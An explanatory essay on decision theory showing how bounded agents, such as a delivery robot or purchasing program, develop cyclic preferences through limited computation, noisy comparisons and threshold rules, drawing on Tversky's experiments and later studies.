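# Why bounded AI agents can have cyclic preferences

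## Utility functions, transitive preferences and limited computation

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Economists and philosophers use utility functions to describe rational choice, and some designers of artificial intelligence use them to specify what a machine should pursue. If A has a higher number than B, and B has a higher number than C, then A has a higher number than C. An agent that always picks the outcome with the higher number will therefore never choose A over B, B over C and C over A. But an agent with a single, unchanging utility function can still make those three choices, because it has to work out which option scores higher before it picks, and it may not have enough time, memory or computation to do so correctly.

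### Preference, utility and a robot with three routes

In decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices, an agent prefers A to B when it considers A more desirable or choice-worthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) starts from two conditions on preferences. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two options, ranking one above the other or both equally. Transitivity requires that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A preference cycle is a closed chain of pairwise preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, and it violates transitivity.

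Numbers can represent an agent's preferences over a finite set of options exactly when those preferences are complete and transitive. A cycle would require u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), where u(A) is the number assigned to A, so u(A) would have to be greater than itself. If the preferences are complete and transitive, we can rank the options from worst to best, with ties sharing a rank, and use each option's rank as its number.

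Numbers of this kind only rank outcomes, which is not enough when outcomes are uncertain. An even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, which beats the 2.5 average of an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. Raising the 5 to 10 leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged, but it lifts the second average to 5, so the second option now wins. Decision theorists therefore also measure the distances between outcomes, by asking about lotteries. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone ranks holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff from worst to best. Set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. If this person is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is 0.75. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by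 its probability. Expected utilities are single numbers too, so an agent that maximised them without error could not have cyclic preferences either.

Suppose a designer gives a delivery robot a global utility function, meaning one rule that scores every complete outcome. The score is the number of parcels that reach their addresses by noon. Route A delivers 8 parcels with probability 0.6 and 13 with probability 0.4, so its expected utility is 10. Route B always delivers 9. Route C delivers 10 with probability 0.8 and none with probability 0.2, for an expected utility of 8. The correct order, from best to worst, is A, B, C. But the robot has time to forecast only three outcomes per decision. When a pair of routes has more than three possible outcomes in total, the robot compares only the most likely outcome of each route.

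| Choice | Outcomes to forecast | Robot's figures | Robot picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 3 | A 10, B 9 | A |
| B or C | 3 | B 9, C 8 | B |
| C or A | 4 (too many) | C 10, A 8 | C |

The robot's choices form a cycle even though its utility function has not changed. In any such cycle, at least one choice must contradict the utility function, and here it is the last one. If the robot had had time to consider a fourth outcome, it would have chosen Route A. Mistakes like this can lose an agent money. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to an agent with cyclic preferences, that returns the agent to its starting point with less money.

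Like every real agent, the robot is a bounded agent, meaning that it has limited time, memory or computation for each decision. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of an offer of £100 for finding the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. Most people would not win the money, even though the answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic they already accept. An agent without limits would be certain of the answer.

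The same textbook calculates the storage needed for a full set of opinions in a robot that considers only 50 independent yes-or-no propositions. The probabilities of the individual propositions don't determine the probabilities of their combinations, so the robot must store a probability for each of the 2⁵⁰ combinations (about 1.1 quadrillion), and as many utilities. Designers can reduce these numbers by making assumptions. If only 20 of the propositions matter to the robot's goals, it needs about a million utilities (2²⁰). If the value of a combination is also the sum of separate contributions, it needs only 40. Similar savings are possible for probabilities. Even so, according to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, exact maximisation generally remains infeasible, and working systems approximate it, for instance by looking only a few steps ahead.

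None of this counts against expected utility as a standard. The principle specifies which act an agent should choose, but not how the agent should find it. An agent that chooses the best act by habit or rule of thumb satisfies the principle as fully as one that calculates, and usually with less computation. It fails to satisfy the principle when the shortcut misses the best act, as the robot's did with C and A.

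### Two senses of having a utility function

The robot has a utility function in the sense that its designer wrote one into its program. But people also say an agent has a utility function when an observer can assign numbers to its options that match its choices. No such numbers exist when the choices form a cycle, so in this second sense the robot has no utility function over the three routes.

An agent can also behave as if it were maximising a utility function that its program does not contain. For example, a robot might be programmed only to scan a room and fire a laser at anything blue. An observer might describe it as minimising the amount of blue in the world, and that description might fit its behaviour for a long time. But the program does not represent the amount of blue, and the robot would keep firing at a blue hologram that no laser can remove.

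People who disagree about whether an agent "really" has a utility function often mean different things by it. Consider a chess program that picks some moves by quick rules, such as giving check whenever it can, and others by searching ten moves deep. Some of its moves will not be the best available. One view is that the program still has a utility function, winning, and pursues it imperfectly. On this view, even circular choices would show only that some choices were poor, not that the goal was circular. Others ask what justifies attributing a hidden, orderly goal to the program when its choices do not follow one. The first view is harder to defend for people, because nothing known about the brain suggests that one part of it holds a clean utility function that the rest carries out badly.

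Each side has a good case for its own example. The chess program's code and the rules of chess give evidence of its goal that doesn't depend on its moves. Chess also has a correct answer that the program can fail to find. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* recounts that Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that either White has a winning strategy, or Black has one, or each player can force a draw. Two ideal players who cared only about winning would therefore agree to a draw, or one would resign, before the first move. There is no comparable record of a person's goal, so if the person's choices cycle, "pursues a utility function badly" and "has no utility function" may describe the behaviour equally well.

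An observer can always keep an inferred utility function by redescribing the options. If "Route A when the alternative is B" and "Route A when the alternative is C" count as different options, the robot's three choices involve six options and no longer form a cycle. Enough redescription can fit a utility function to any behaviour, so it explains nothing. The philosopher John Broome, whose position the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, holds that the description of an option should include the context of the choice only if the context really changes the option for the agent. Otherwise, the option should keep the same value throughout. By the designer's measure, Route A delivers the same parcels whatever the alternative, so treating it as two options would only hide a mistake.

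When a robot's preferences cycle because its computation is limited, the designed utility function should remain the standard for judging its choices. We can call a choice an error only if there is a correct answer to compare it with, and the robot's choices alone do not determine that answer.

### The ideal and the working system in *Creating Friendly AI*

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) is a book-length design for the goals of a benevolent AI, including one that can rewrite its own code. It is an early attempt by an AI theorist to describe both an ideal agent and a machine that falls short of that ideal. Yudkowsky separates supergoals, which the system values for themselves, from subgoals, which it values only because it predicts that they lead to supergoals.

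The ideal comes first, as a formula that Yudkowsky gives in words. Each supergoal *i* has a desirability *d*ᵢ, and a state of the world *w* fulfils it to some degree *f*ᵢ(*w*). The desirability of the state is the sum over all independent supergoals:

D(*w*) = Σᵢ *d*ᵢ · *f*ᵢ(*w*)

The desirability of an action *a* then weights each state that might result by its probability. With finitely many states:

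D(*a*) = Σ_w P(*w* | *a*) · D(*w*)

The system takes the action with the highest total, which is equivalent to maximizing expected utility. Yudkowsky points out that subgoals do not appear in the formula, because it links every decision directly to the supergoals. An agent that computed the formula exactly would assign one number to each action, so its preferences could not be cyclic.

Yudkowsky thought this neat picture had to be "messed up considerably" before it could describe a functioning mind. Because the system has limited computation, it needs plans that it can revise as news arrives, plans that tolerate likely changes, and heuristics that make local suggestions for non-local reasons. Subgoals return as what Yudkowsky calls local questions. The system treats each one as a problem with a limited horizon of relevance, which lets it build its plan piece by piece with comparatively little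 computation. The delivery robot, for example, might work on crossing a bridge without checking at every metre how the crossing affects the noon total. The system also has to decide how much computation to use on improving a plan, weighing it against the faster progress or avoided errors that the improvement could bring.

The system's real goals could therefore be either the formula or the machinery, and Yudkowsky chooses the formula. He argues that a system that can examine itself should treat the formula as the standard of correct reasoning, and its actual goal system as "a design approximation to this normative standard". On this view, short predictive horizons and out-of-date subgoals cause malfunctions that the system would want to repair. Yudkowsky calls these "non-malicious" mistakes, meaning that the system fails to achieve its supergoals but has not changed or misread them.

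Yudkowsky describes a system in which desirability spreads by association. If loud noises were desirable and the system observed lightning together with thunder, it would come to value flashes and start blinking its monitor on and off, even though this made no noise. A system that tracked causes would instead look for something that makes a noise. The difference matters for cyclic preferences because only a system with a standard for judging its shortcuts can recognise a circular set of choices as a fault in those shortcuts.

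Yudkowsky's account of generic goal systems does not discuss transitivity. It comes closest when it quotes a passage on human psychology from Wilson and Keil (1999), which says that people "do not always have well-ordered preferences". A cycle like the delivery robot's would fit among the non-malicious mistakes, but we can't tell whether the machinery will cycle just from knowing that it is an approximation. Two approximations can be equally close to the formula on average even if only one of them contradicts itself from one comparison to the next. Yudkowsky also expected non-malicious mistakes to become rarer as an AI grew more intelligent, but he did not base this general expectation on an analysis of how local judgements combine into an ordering.

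Good reasoning alone may not be enough to guarantee transitive preferences. MacIver (2018) argues that even a fully rational reasoner, one who satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility and updates beliefs correctly, will show intransitive preferences if parts of the reasoning are black boxes, which return answers without showing how they reached them, and the reasoner doesn't know the full set of options in advance. MacIver had not checked every detail of the argument, so it is best taken as a suggestion. Still, both conditions are common in a machine that builds its decisions from answers to local questions.

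Some philosophers trace cycles to an agent's values rather than to limited computation. *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (Baumann, 2022) describes Fred, who prefers a $4 plate of spaghetti to a $2 slice of pizza, and a $6 saltimbocca to the spaghetti, because a $2 difference hardly matters to him. He also prefers the pizza to the saltimbocca, because a $4 difference does matter. Baumann finds nothing irrational in this. More computing time would have broken the delivery robot's cycle, but on Baumann's account it would not change Fred's preferences, because he has already noticed everything relevant.

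## Which evaluation errors produce cycles

An agent can misjudge its options badly and still have transitive preferences. Suppose it estimates a context-free score s(X) for each option X, which doesn't depend on what X is compared with or on when or how X is described. Suppose also that it prefers one option to another exactly when the first has the higher score. If s(A) > s(B) and s(B) > s(C), then s(A) > s(C), so the agent prefers A to C, just as an exact utility maximiser would if these scores were its utilities. The same reasoning applies to chains of any length, even if the scores are inaccurate.

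The delivery robot scored routes by expected utility when it had time, and by their most likely outcomes when it did not.

| Method | Route A | Route B | Route C | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 10 | 9 | 8 | A, B, C |
| Most likely outcome | 8 | 9 | 10 | C, B, A |

Either method alone gives a transitive order. The second order is exactly backwards, so a robot that always used it would choose the worst route whenever that route was available, but its preferences would never form a cycle. The cycle arose because the robot switched methods, scoring Route A at 10 when comparing it with B and at 8 when comparing it with C.

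An agent that scores A, B and C equally and breaks ties by taking the first option mentioned will choose A from "A or B", B from "B or C" and C from "C or A". This is not a preference cycle, because the agent has no preference between the options. A fixed rule for ties, such as alphabetical order, would prevent these cyclic choices.

A cycle can therefore occur only if an estimate changes between comparisons. The estimate may depend on the rival option, the prediction budget (the computation the agent may use to forecast consequences), when the comparison is made, or how the option is described. Random noise may also change it.

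Some agents compare options without scoring them separately. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) describes comparisons with a function v(x, y), which measures how strongly the agent prefers x to y and is positive when the agent prefers x. If the agent has one score per option, v(x, y) = s(x) − s(y). In regret theory, the value of taking x depends on how much the agent would regret missing y. The value of x can therefore change with the alternative, which makes cycles possible.

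Adding up the strengths around a loop shows which errors matter. With one score per option, the sum is

[s(A) − s(B)] + [s(B) − s(C)] + [s(C) − s(A)] = 0,

so the three terms cannot all be positive, as a cycle would require. Now write each estimated difference as the true difference in utility plus an error. The true differences also add up to zero, so in a cycle the errors must add up to more than zero. For the robot, the true differences were +1, +1 and −2, and its estimates were +1, +1 and +2. The whole error, +4, was in the comparison of C with A. An agent that overrated Route A by 100 parcels in every comparison would make much larger errors, but they would cancel: +100 when it compared A with B, and −100 when it compared C with A.

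### Random errors in single comparisons

Suppose the true order is A, B, C, and the agent gets each pair wrong with probability *e*, independently of the other pairs. The three comparisons have eight possible sets of answers, two of which are cycles.

| Cycle | Wrong comparisons | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C, C over A | A with C | *e*(1 − *e*)² |
| B over A, C over B, A over C | A with B, and B with C | *e*²(1 − *e*) |

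The chance of a cycle is the sum of the two:

*e*(1 − *e*)² + *e*²(1 − *e*) = *e*(1 − *e*)[(1 − *e*) + *e*] = *e*(1 − *e*).

At *e* = 0.1 the chance of a cycle is 9%, and nearly all of it comes from the first pattern (8.1%). At *e* = 0.5 the agent is choosing at random, so all eight sets of answers are equally likely and the chance of a cycle reaches its maximum of 25%. Above that error rate, cycles become rarer again, and an agent that got every comparison wrong would rank the options transitively, in reverse order.

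So an absence of cycles is weak evidence of accuracy. At *e* = 0.1, the agent makes at least one mistake in 27.1% of triples, but about two-thirds of the triples with mistakes still form an order. But cycles become hard to avoid as the number of options grows. Ten options contain 120 triples, and at the same error rate an average of 10.8 of them would be cyclic.

Error rates usually differ between pairs, and the error rate on the best and worst options affects the chance of a cycle most. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani give an example in which the agent errs 5% of the time on each of the two neighbouring pairs and 25% of the time on A and C. The chance of a cycle is then 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.75, or about 23%. A and C might instead be the easiest pair to compare, because they are furthest apart in value. If the agent erred on them only 1% of the time, the chance of a cycle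 would be about 1%.

These figures assume that the agent draws fresh noise for every comparison. If it ran one random simulation of each option, stored the results and used them in every comparison, the scores would still be noisy, but they would be context-free and could not produce a cycle.

### Majority choices

A researcher can separate chance cycles from persistent ones by repeating each comparison many times. Let p(x, y) be the probability that the agent picks x over y. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, sets out several conditions on these probabilities, including two standard ones:

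- Weak stochastic transitivity: if p(A, B) and p(B, C) are both at least 1/2, then p(A, C) is at least 1/2.
- Strong stochastic transitivity: if p(A, B) and p(B, C) are both at least 1/2, then p(A, C) is at least as large as the larger of the two.

Weak stochastic transitivity rules out cycles in majority choices, and a broad class of noisy agents satisfies it. Suppose an agent estimates the difference between x and y as u(x) − u(y) + ε, where u is its true utility function and ε is noise. Suppose also that the noise has a median of zero, so it is positive half the time and negative half the time, and that small errors in both directions are possible. If u(x) is greater than u(y), the agent picks x whenever the noise is positive, and also when it is negative but too small to cancel the true difference, so it picks x more than half the time. If the two utilities are equal, it picks each option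 half the time. Majority choices therefore follow the utility function, which makes them transitive. This holds even if the noise is much larger for some pairs than for others.

Strong stochastic transitivity does depend on how the noise varies. If every pair has the same distribution of noise, then the agent is more reliable when the difference in utility is larger. The difference between A and C is at least as large as the other two, so the strong condition holds. It can fail when some pairs are harder to compare. He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, study a model with this feature:

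p(x, y) = F([u(x) − u(y)] / d(x, y)).

Here F is an increasing function with F(0) = 1/2, and d(x, y) measures how much the options differ in kind. Larger differences in kind make options harder to compare. He and Natenzon illustrate the model with a 1969 experiment by Tversky and Russo, who asked prison inmates in Michigan to pick the larger of two rectangles. Rectangle B was slightly smaller than rectangle A and had a similar shape, while C had the same area as B but a very different shape. The inmates correctly chose A over B 85% of the time, and split evenly between B and C. Strong stochastic transitivity would require them to choose A over C at least 85% of the time, but they did so only 67% of the time, because the difference in shape made the same difference in area harder to see.

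A route planner could show the same pattern. If two routes share all but one street, a wrong forecast for the shared streets affects both equally and cancels out. If they share no streets, every forecasting error affects the comparison.

An agent that satisfies the weak condition can still produce cycles often in single runs. In one of Si's examples, p(A, B) and p(B, C) are 0.9 and p(A, C) is 0.6. The majority choices form a consistent ranking, and only the strong condition fails. But if the errors are independent, an agent with these probabilities has a 33% chance of a cycle each time it makes the three comparisons. He and Natenzon cite studies of human choice, which often find failures of the strong condition but only occasional failures of the weak one. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) found in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that language models'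 choices also break the strong condition.

If an agent's majority choices form a cycle, then for at least one pair it picks the worse option more than half the time, or favours one of two equally good options. A systematic error, such as a constant bias towards C when the rival is A, can cause this. So can noise that averages zero but has a lopsided distribution. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) describes someone choosing between a sure payment of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of 20, whose attitude to risk varies from one choice to the next. They take the sure payment 60% of the time. The gamble still has the higher utility on average, because when they prefer it, the difference in utility is large.

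Lopsided noise can produce a full cycle. Suppose that an agent compares routes by simulating each one once and picking the higher figure. Each route has three equally likely results:

| Route | Possible results | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

A beats B in five of the nine equally likely combinations, B beats C in five, and C beats A in five. Adding 0.1 to each of A's results would make A the best route without changing any of these counts. If the agent repeated each comparison thousands of times and went with the majority, it would almost certainly end up with a cycle. If it averaged thousands of simulations of each route before comparing them, it would almost certainly find that A was best.

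Correlated noise can have the same effect. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani describe an agent whose ranking changes from one choice to the next and is equally likely to be ABC, BCA or CAB, from best to worst. Each ranking is transitive, but the agent picks A over B with probability two-thirds, and likewise B over C and C over A. A bounded agent might behave like this if each decision rested on one guess about the traffic, which shifted its estimates for all three routes together. A researcher would get the same figures by pooling the choices of three agents without noise, each with a different one of these rankings. Si traces this example to Condorcet's voting paradox of 1785 and warns that pooled choices can make individuals seem to struggle to compare options when they merely have different tastes.

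It is hard to tell from choices alone whether a majority cycle comes from noise or from the preferences themselves. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues therefore used response times from two experiments in which people chose repeatedly between lotteries. People tend to decide slowly when they are nearly indifferent, which is also when noise is most likely to change their choice. If noise caused the cycles, most cycles should include a slow decision. Majority choices broke weak stochastic transitivity in 21% of the possible cycles in one experiment and 15% in the other. In 54% and 90% of these violations, respectively, every decision was fast. After a stricter test, the researchers concluded that a substantial share of the violations came from nontransitive preferences. This conclusion assumes that stronger preferences produce faster decisions, which is well supported in people but need not be true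 of a machine that spends the same time on every comparison.

### Patterns that resemble cycles

Under menu dependence, an agent's choice between two options changes when a third becomes available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest who politely declines the last apple in the fruit basket but would have taken it if the basket had also held an orange. The orange reverses her choice between an apple and nothing, but this differs from a pairwise cycle because there is no closed chain of preferences.

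A cycle implies menu dependence if the agent must choose one of the three options. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and picks A from all three. Removing B, which it did not choose, will make it switch to C. Menu dependence does not imply a cycle, because an agent can have transitive pairwise preferences and still make choices from larger menus that conflict with them.

A preference that changes over time can also look like a cycle. Imagine that the delivery robot has enough time to calculate every expected utility. At nine o'clock it picks Route A over B and B over C. Then a bridge closes, the expected utility of A falls from 10 to 7, and the robot picks C over A. Its log now contains all three choices of a cycle, although the robot's ranking was transitive at every moment. Repeating the earlier comparisons would show that its ranking had changed, because the robot would now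 pick B over A. If no bridge had closed and the robot's estimate had drifted instead, the same three choices would be the result of an evaluation error.

An agent may also refuse to rank two options, which makes its preferences incomplete. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, describe a rule for options scored on three criteria. The rule ranks one option at least as high as another if it does at least as well on two or more criteria and does not trail by 2 or more on any. It leaves x = (0, 0, 2) and y = (1, 1, 0) unranked, because x does at least as well as y on only one criterion and y trails x by 2 on the third.

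Such a refusal can prevent a cycle. Among the options (2, 0, 1), (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 2), the first beats the second on two criteria, the second beats the third on two, and the third beats the first on two. An agent that only counted criteria would therefore have cyclic preferences. But each winner trails by 2 on the remaining criterion, so under the full rule the agent ranks none of the pairs.

Incomparability is harder to distinguish from a cyclic preference when the agent is forced to choose. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that people who compare language models' answers usually have to pick one, even when they find the two incomparable. They may then choose at random and later reverse their choice, which makes them look irrational. Someone who tossed a coin for each pair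 among three incomparable answers would produce a cycle 25% of the time without having a cyclic preference.

Finally, an agent may be unable to detect small differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before. A drinker who dislikes sugar cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups, and so is indifferent between them, but prefers the first cup to the last. The drinker's indifference is therefore not transitive.

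This limit does not create a cycle of strict preferences, in which the agent prefers each option to the next. If the agent prefers x to y only when u(x) − u(y) exceeds some positive threshold, utility falls at each step in a chain of preferences. The chain can therefore never return to its starting point, even if the threshold differs from pair to pair. The drinker could still lose out by accepting swaps between neighbouring cups until reaching the sweetest one. Cycles of strict preference become possible when an agent uses another criterion to rank options whose difference in utility it cannot detect, as happens under some threshold rules.

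## Cheap comparison rules that go in circles

A comparison rule takes two options and returns the preferred one, often without working out what either is worth. It may use only the differences between them, or only some of those differences. This saves computation, but because the agent never gives each option a single score, its choices may not form a consistent ranking.

### Ignoring small differences

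Suppose a purchasing program chooses between suppliers' offers, and the utility of an offer is its quality plus its saving.

| Offer | Quality | Saving | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| C | 2 | 7 | 9 |

The program uses a threshold rule, also known as a lexicographic semiorder, instead of adding the figures. If the two qualities differ by more than 2, it takes the offer with the higher quality. Otherwise, it takes the offer with the larger saving.

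A and B differ by 2 in quality, so the program goes by saving and picks B. B and C also differ by 2, so it picks C. But A and C differ by 4, so it goes by quality and picks A. The program therefore prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. Only the last choice is wrong, but it ranks the least valuable offer above the most valuable one.

The cycle arises because two negligible differences can add up to a large one, as with the grains of sugar in the coffee. A threshold of zero would prevent it, because the agent would then consider the saving only when two offers were exactly equal in quality.

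When quality decides, the program doesn't need to find out the saving. It also never needs an exchange rate between the two. A threshold can also make sense as a way to allow for measurement error. Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) gives the example of an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable. If two applicants' scores differ by more than 3 points, the employer picks the higher scorer. Otherwise, the employer treats them as equally bright and picks the more experienced one.

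Comparing options attribute by attribute can save work even when the agent uses every attribute. To score two options separately, an agent must convert 2*n* values to a common scale, where *n* is the number of attributes. If it first subtracts the values on each attribute, it does *n* easy subtractions in matching units and then converts only the *n* differences. Tversky adds that the agent can cancel differences of about the same size and can see at once when one option is better on every attribute.

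These savings apply to a single comparison. An agent that scores each option and stores the results needs only ten scores to rank ten options, while an agent that compares every pair needs 45 comparisons. To pick only a winner, the second agent can make nine comparisons, matching the winner of each against the next option. But if its preferences are cyclic, the result depends on the order. Among the three offers above, the one left out of the first comparison always wins.

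### Counting wins

Now suppose the program rates three other offers on price, speed and reliability, where higher is better, and an offer's utility is the sum of its ratings.

| Offer | Price | Speed | Reliability | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| F | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |

A program that counts the attributes on which each offer wins will prefer D to E (speed and reliability), E to F (price and reliability) and F to D (price and speed). In effect, this is a majority vote with one vote per attribute, and the cycle is Condorcet's voting paradox. The rule requires only which offer is better on each attribute, not by how much, so its mistakes can be large. If D's reliability rose from 4 to 9, D's utility would double to 10, but the program would still prefer F, which wins on price and speed.

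An agent that prefers whichever lottery is more likely to give the higher result is also counting wins, here across combinations of outcomes. This is why the routes that the agent compared by single simulations formed a cycle. The effect is known as the Steinhaus-Trybula paradox. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed lotteries around it and found that cycles could be people's most common pattern of choice, even after allowing for noisy choices based on transitive preferences.

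A rule can produce cycles even when it uses all the information that counting discards. Suppose the program squares each difference and keeps its sign, so that large gaps receive extra weight. E leads D by 4 on price and trails it by 1 on speed and 3 on reliability. The signed squares add up to 16 − 1 − 9 = 6, so the program prefers E to D. By the same arithmetic, it prefers F to E and D to F. This is the reverse of the cycle that counting produced.

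Tversky proved a theorem about a large family of such rules. The agent prefers *x* to *y* when

Σᵢ φᵢ(uᵢ(*x*) − uᵢ(*y*)) > 0.

Here uᵢ is an option's value on attribute *i*, and φᵢ is a continuous, increasing function that determines how much a difference on that attribute counts. A lead and a deficit of the same size have equal and opposite effects. If the options have three or more attributes, these preferences are transitive only if every φᵢ is linear, so that doubling a difference always doubles its effect. The rule then gives the same answers as adding up a score for each option and comparing the totals. With two attributes, the preferences are transitive only if the two functions are the same apart from a change of units.

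The threshold rule is an extreme case in which φ is zero for small differences in quality. The function for saving has no such flat region, so two attributes are enough for a cycle. Counting treats every attribute alike and needs at least three attributes for a cycle. The theorem shows that a cycle exists among the possible options, but not how often an agent will meet one. Tversky thought the cycles could be very hard to find for an experimenter who did not know the functions.

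### Applying criteria in a fixed order

A commuter choosing between routes X, Y and Z compares their traffic first, and compares their length only if traffic doesn't settle the choice. Y has less traffic than Z, but the commuter can't compare the traffic on any other pair. From shortest to longest, the routes are Z, X and Y. The commuter takes X over Y because it is shorter, Y over Z because it has less traffic, and Z over X because it is shorter.

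This example comes from *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2007). In the paper's model, an agent uses one criterion to remove options and then applies the next criterion to those that remain. This method takes little computation because the agent never has to weigh one criterion against another and needs to measure length only for the routes that survive the traffic test. It also gives an answer when all three routes are open. The traffic test eliminates Z, and the agent picks X because it is shorter than Y.

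Neither criterion is circular by itself, but the cycle arises because traffic ranks only some of the pairs and length decides the others. If the commuter could rank every pair by traffic, length would never matter. Au and Kawai (2011) confirmed in *Sequentially rationalizable choice with transitive rationales* that cycles generally remain possible when a transitive criterion comes first and an ordinary preference ranking second.

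Some rules of this kind are attractive for reasons other than saving computation. Manzini and Mariotti describe an arbitrator who first rejects any allocation if another makes someone better off and nobody worse off, and then chooses the fairest of the rest. Suppose allocation *c* improves on *a* in this way, while *a* is fairer than *b* and *b* is fairer than *c*. The arbitrator chooses *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a*.

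Fixed criteria do rule out another kind of inconsistency. If an option wins every pairwise comparison, it must also win when all the options are available, because no criterion can eliminate it. Manzini and Mariotti proved that such an agent's choices from menus of every size fit a single ranking exactly when its pairwise choices contain no cycle. A designer who knows that an agent works this way can check its consistency by testing only pairs. For agents in general, pairwise tests would miss some forms of menu dependence.

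### Tversky's experiments

Tversky tested whether people use a threshold rule by offering them five gambles.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in probability hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to choose the gamble with the bigger prize when the two were next to each other in the table, and the one with the better chance of winning when they were far apart.

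Eighteen Harvard undergraduates attended a screening session, and Tversky kept the eight whose choices leaned towards this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each of them chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, with others mixed in to make earlier choices harder to remember. Six of the eight students made majority choices that broke weak stochastic transitivity, always in the predicted direction. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time.

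The pattern depended on the spacing of the gambles. In a single session with 36 other students, 13 showed it with the original set. Only six did when Tversky widened the gaps between the chances of winning, and eight did when he narrowed the gaps between the prizes.

In another experiment, 36 students chose between college applicants described by percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. The cleverer applicants had lower ranks on the other two. Fifteen students passed the screening, and Tversky used their earlier choices to estimate how large a difference in intellectual ability each student ignored. He then built new sets of five applicants around those thresholds. In the students' majority choices, 30.7% of triples were cyclic. The threshold rule predicted 30.2%, while the best-fitting model that satisfied weak stochastic transitivity predicted 19.9%.

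None of the students in this experiment realised that their preferences were intransitive. When one saw the record, he or she said "I must have made a mistake somewhere", but later called the threshold rule a reasonable way to choose. Because Tversky selected both the participants and the options, the experiments show that cycles can be produced reliably, but they don't show that cycles are common.

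### Cycles or changing preferences?

Later researchers questioned whether even Tversky's selected participants had cyclic preferences. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, point out that when Iverson and Falmagne corrected Tversky's statistical test in 1985, only one violation remained significant. Regenwetter and his colleagues also argue that weak stochastic transitivity is the wrong test, because people who switch between transitive rankings can violate it.

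Changing rankings can't explain every set of choices, however. They must satisfy the triangle inequality:

p(x, y) + p(y, z) − p(x, z) ≤ 1.

For example, someone who chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time must choose A over C at least 80% of the time. The student who chose a over e only 15% of the time went against the order a, b, c, d, e in 25%, 15%, 20% and 15% of the neighbouring comparisons, which adds up to 75%. If each choice came from some transitive ranking, at least 25% of those rankings must have put a above e, which would mean choosing a about five times in 20. The student chose it three times, and that difference could easily be chance. Using all ten pairs, Regenwetter and colleagues calculated a 34% probability of a mismatch at least as large as this student's. Only one of the eight students violated their model significantly.

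They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using Tversky's gambles with prizes adjusted for inflation, a second set of cash gambles, and a set with non-cash prizes such as film rentals. One student violated the model significantly in both cash sets, and no other student did so in any set.

Despite this evidence, people may still have cyclic preferences. The response times that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues studied suggest that some majority cycles are genuine. But few people seem to follow Tversky's rule when they choose between gambles. Birnbaum (2010) ran three new tests and found few individuals whose choices fitted any lexicographic semiorder.

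The dispute over which rules people use doesn't change the mathematics of those rules. A program that applied a threshold rule without noise to Tversky's gambles could choose a over b, b over c, c over d, d over e and e over a every time. No mixture of transitive rankings can produce those choices.

### Reasons to accept a rule that cycles

Tversky doubted that his participants were irrational. He argued that evaluating options takes effort, and that a rule that takes less effort may approximate a person's true preferences very well in most situations. Anyone who relies on such a rule assumes that the world "is not designed to take advantage of our approximation methods". Tversky designed his gambles to take advantage of them, and suppliers who had worked out a purchasing program's threshold might exploit it in the same way.

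In some environments, a simple rule loses no accuracy. For example, a program might compare two options on yes-or-no attributes in order of importance and choose the one that is better on the first attribute where they differ. If the attributes are worth 4, 2 and 1 points, this always agrees with adding up the points, because 4 is more than 2 + 1. *Ecological rationality and economics* (Ortmann and Spiliopoulos, 2023) describes this condition and two others under which such a rule matches a weighted sum. It cites a study by Şimşek of 51 real-world datasets. In the median dataset, the simple rule did as well as linear regression in about 90% of cases. This supports deciding on one attribute at a time, but it doesn't support using a threshold, and the rule is transitive without one.

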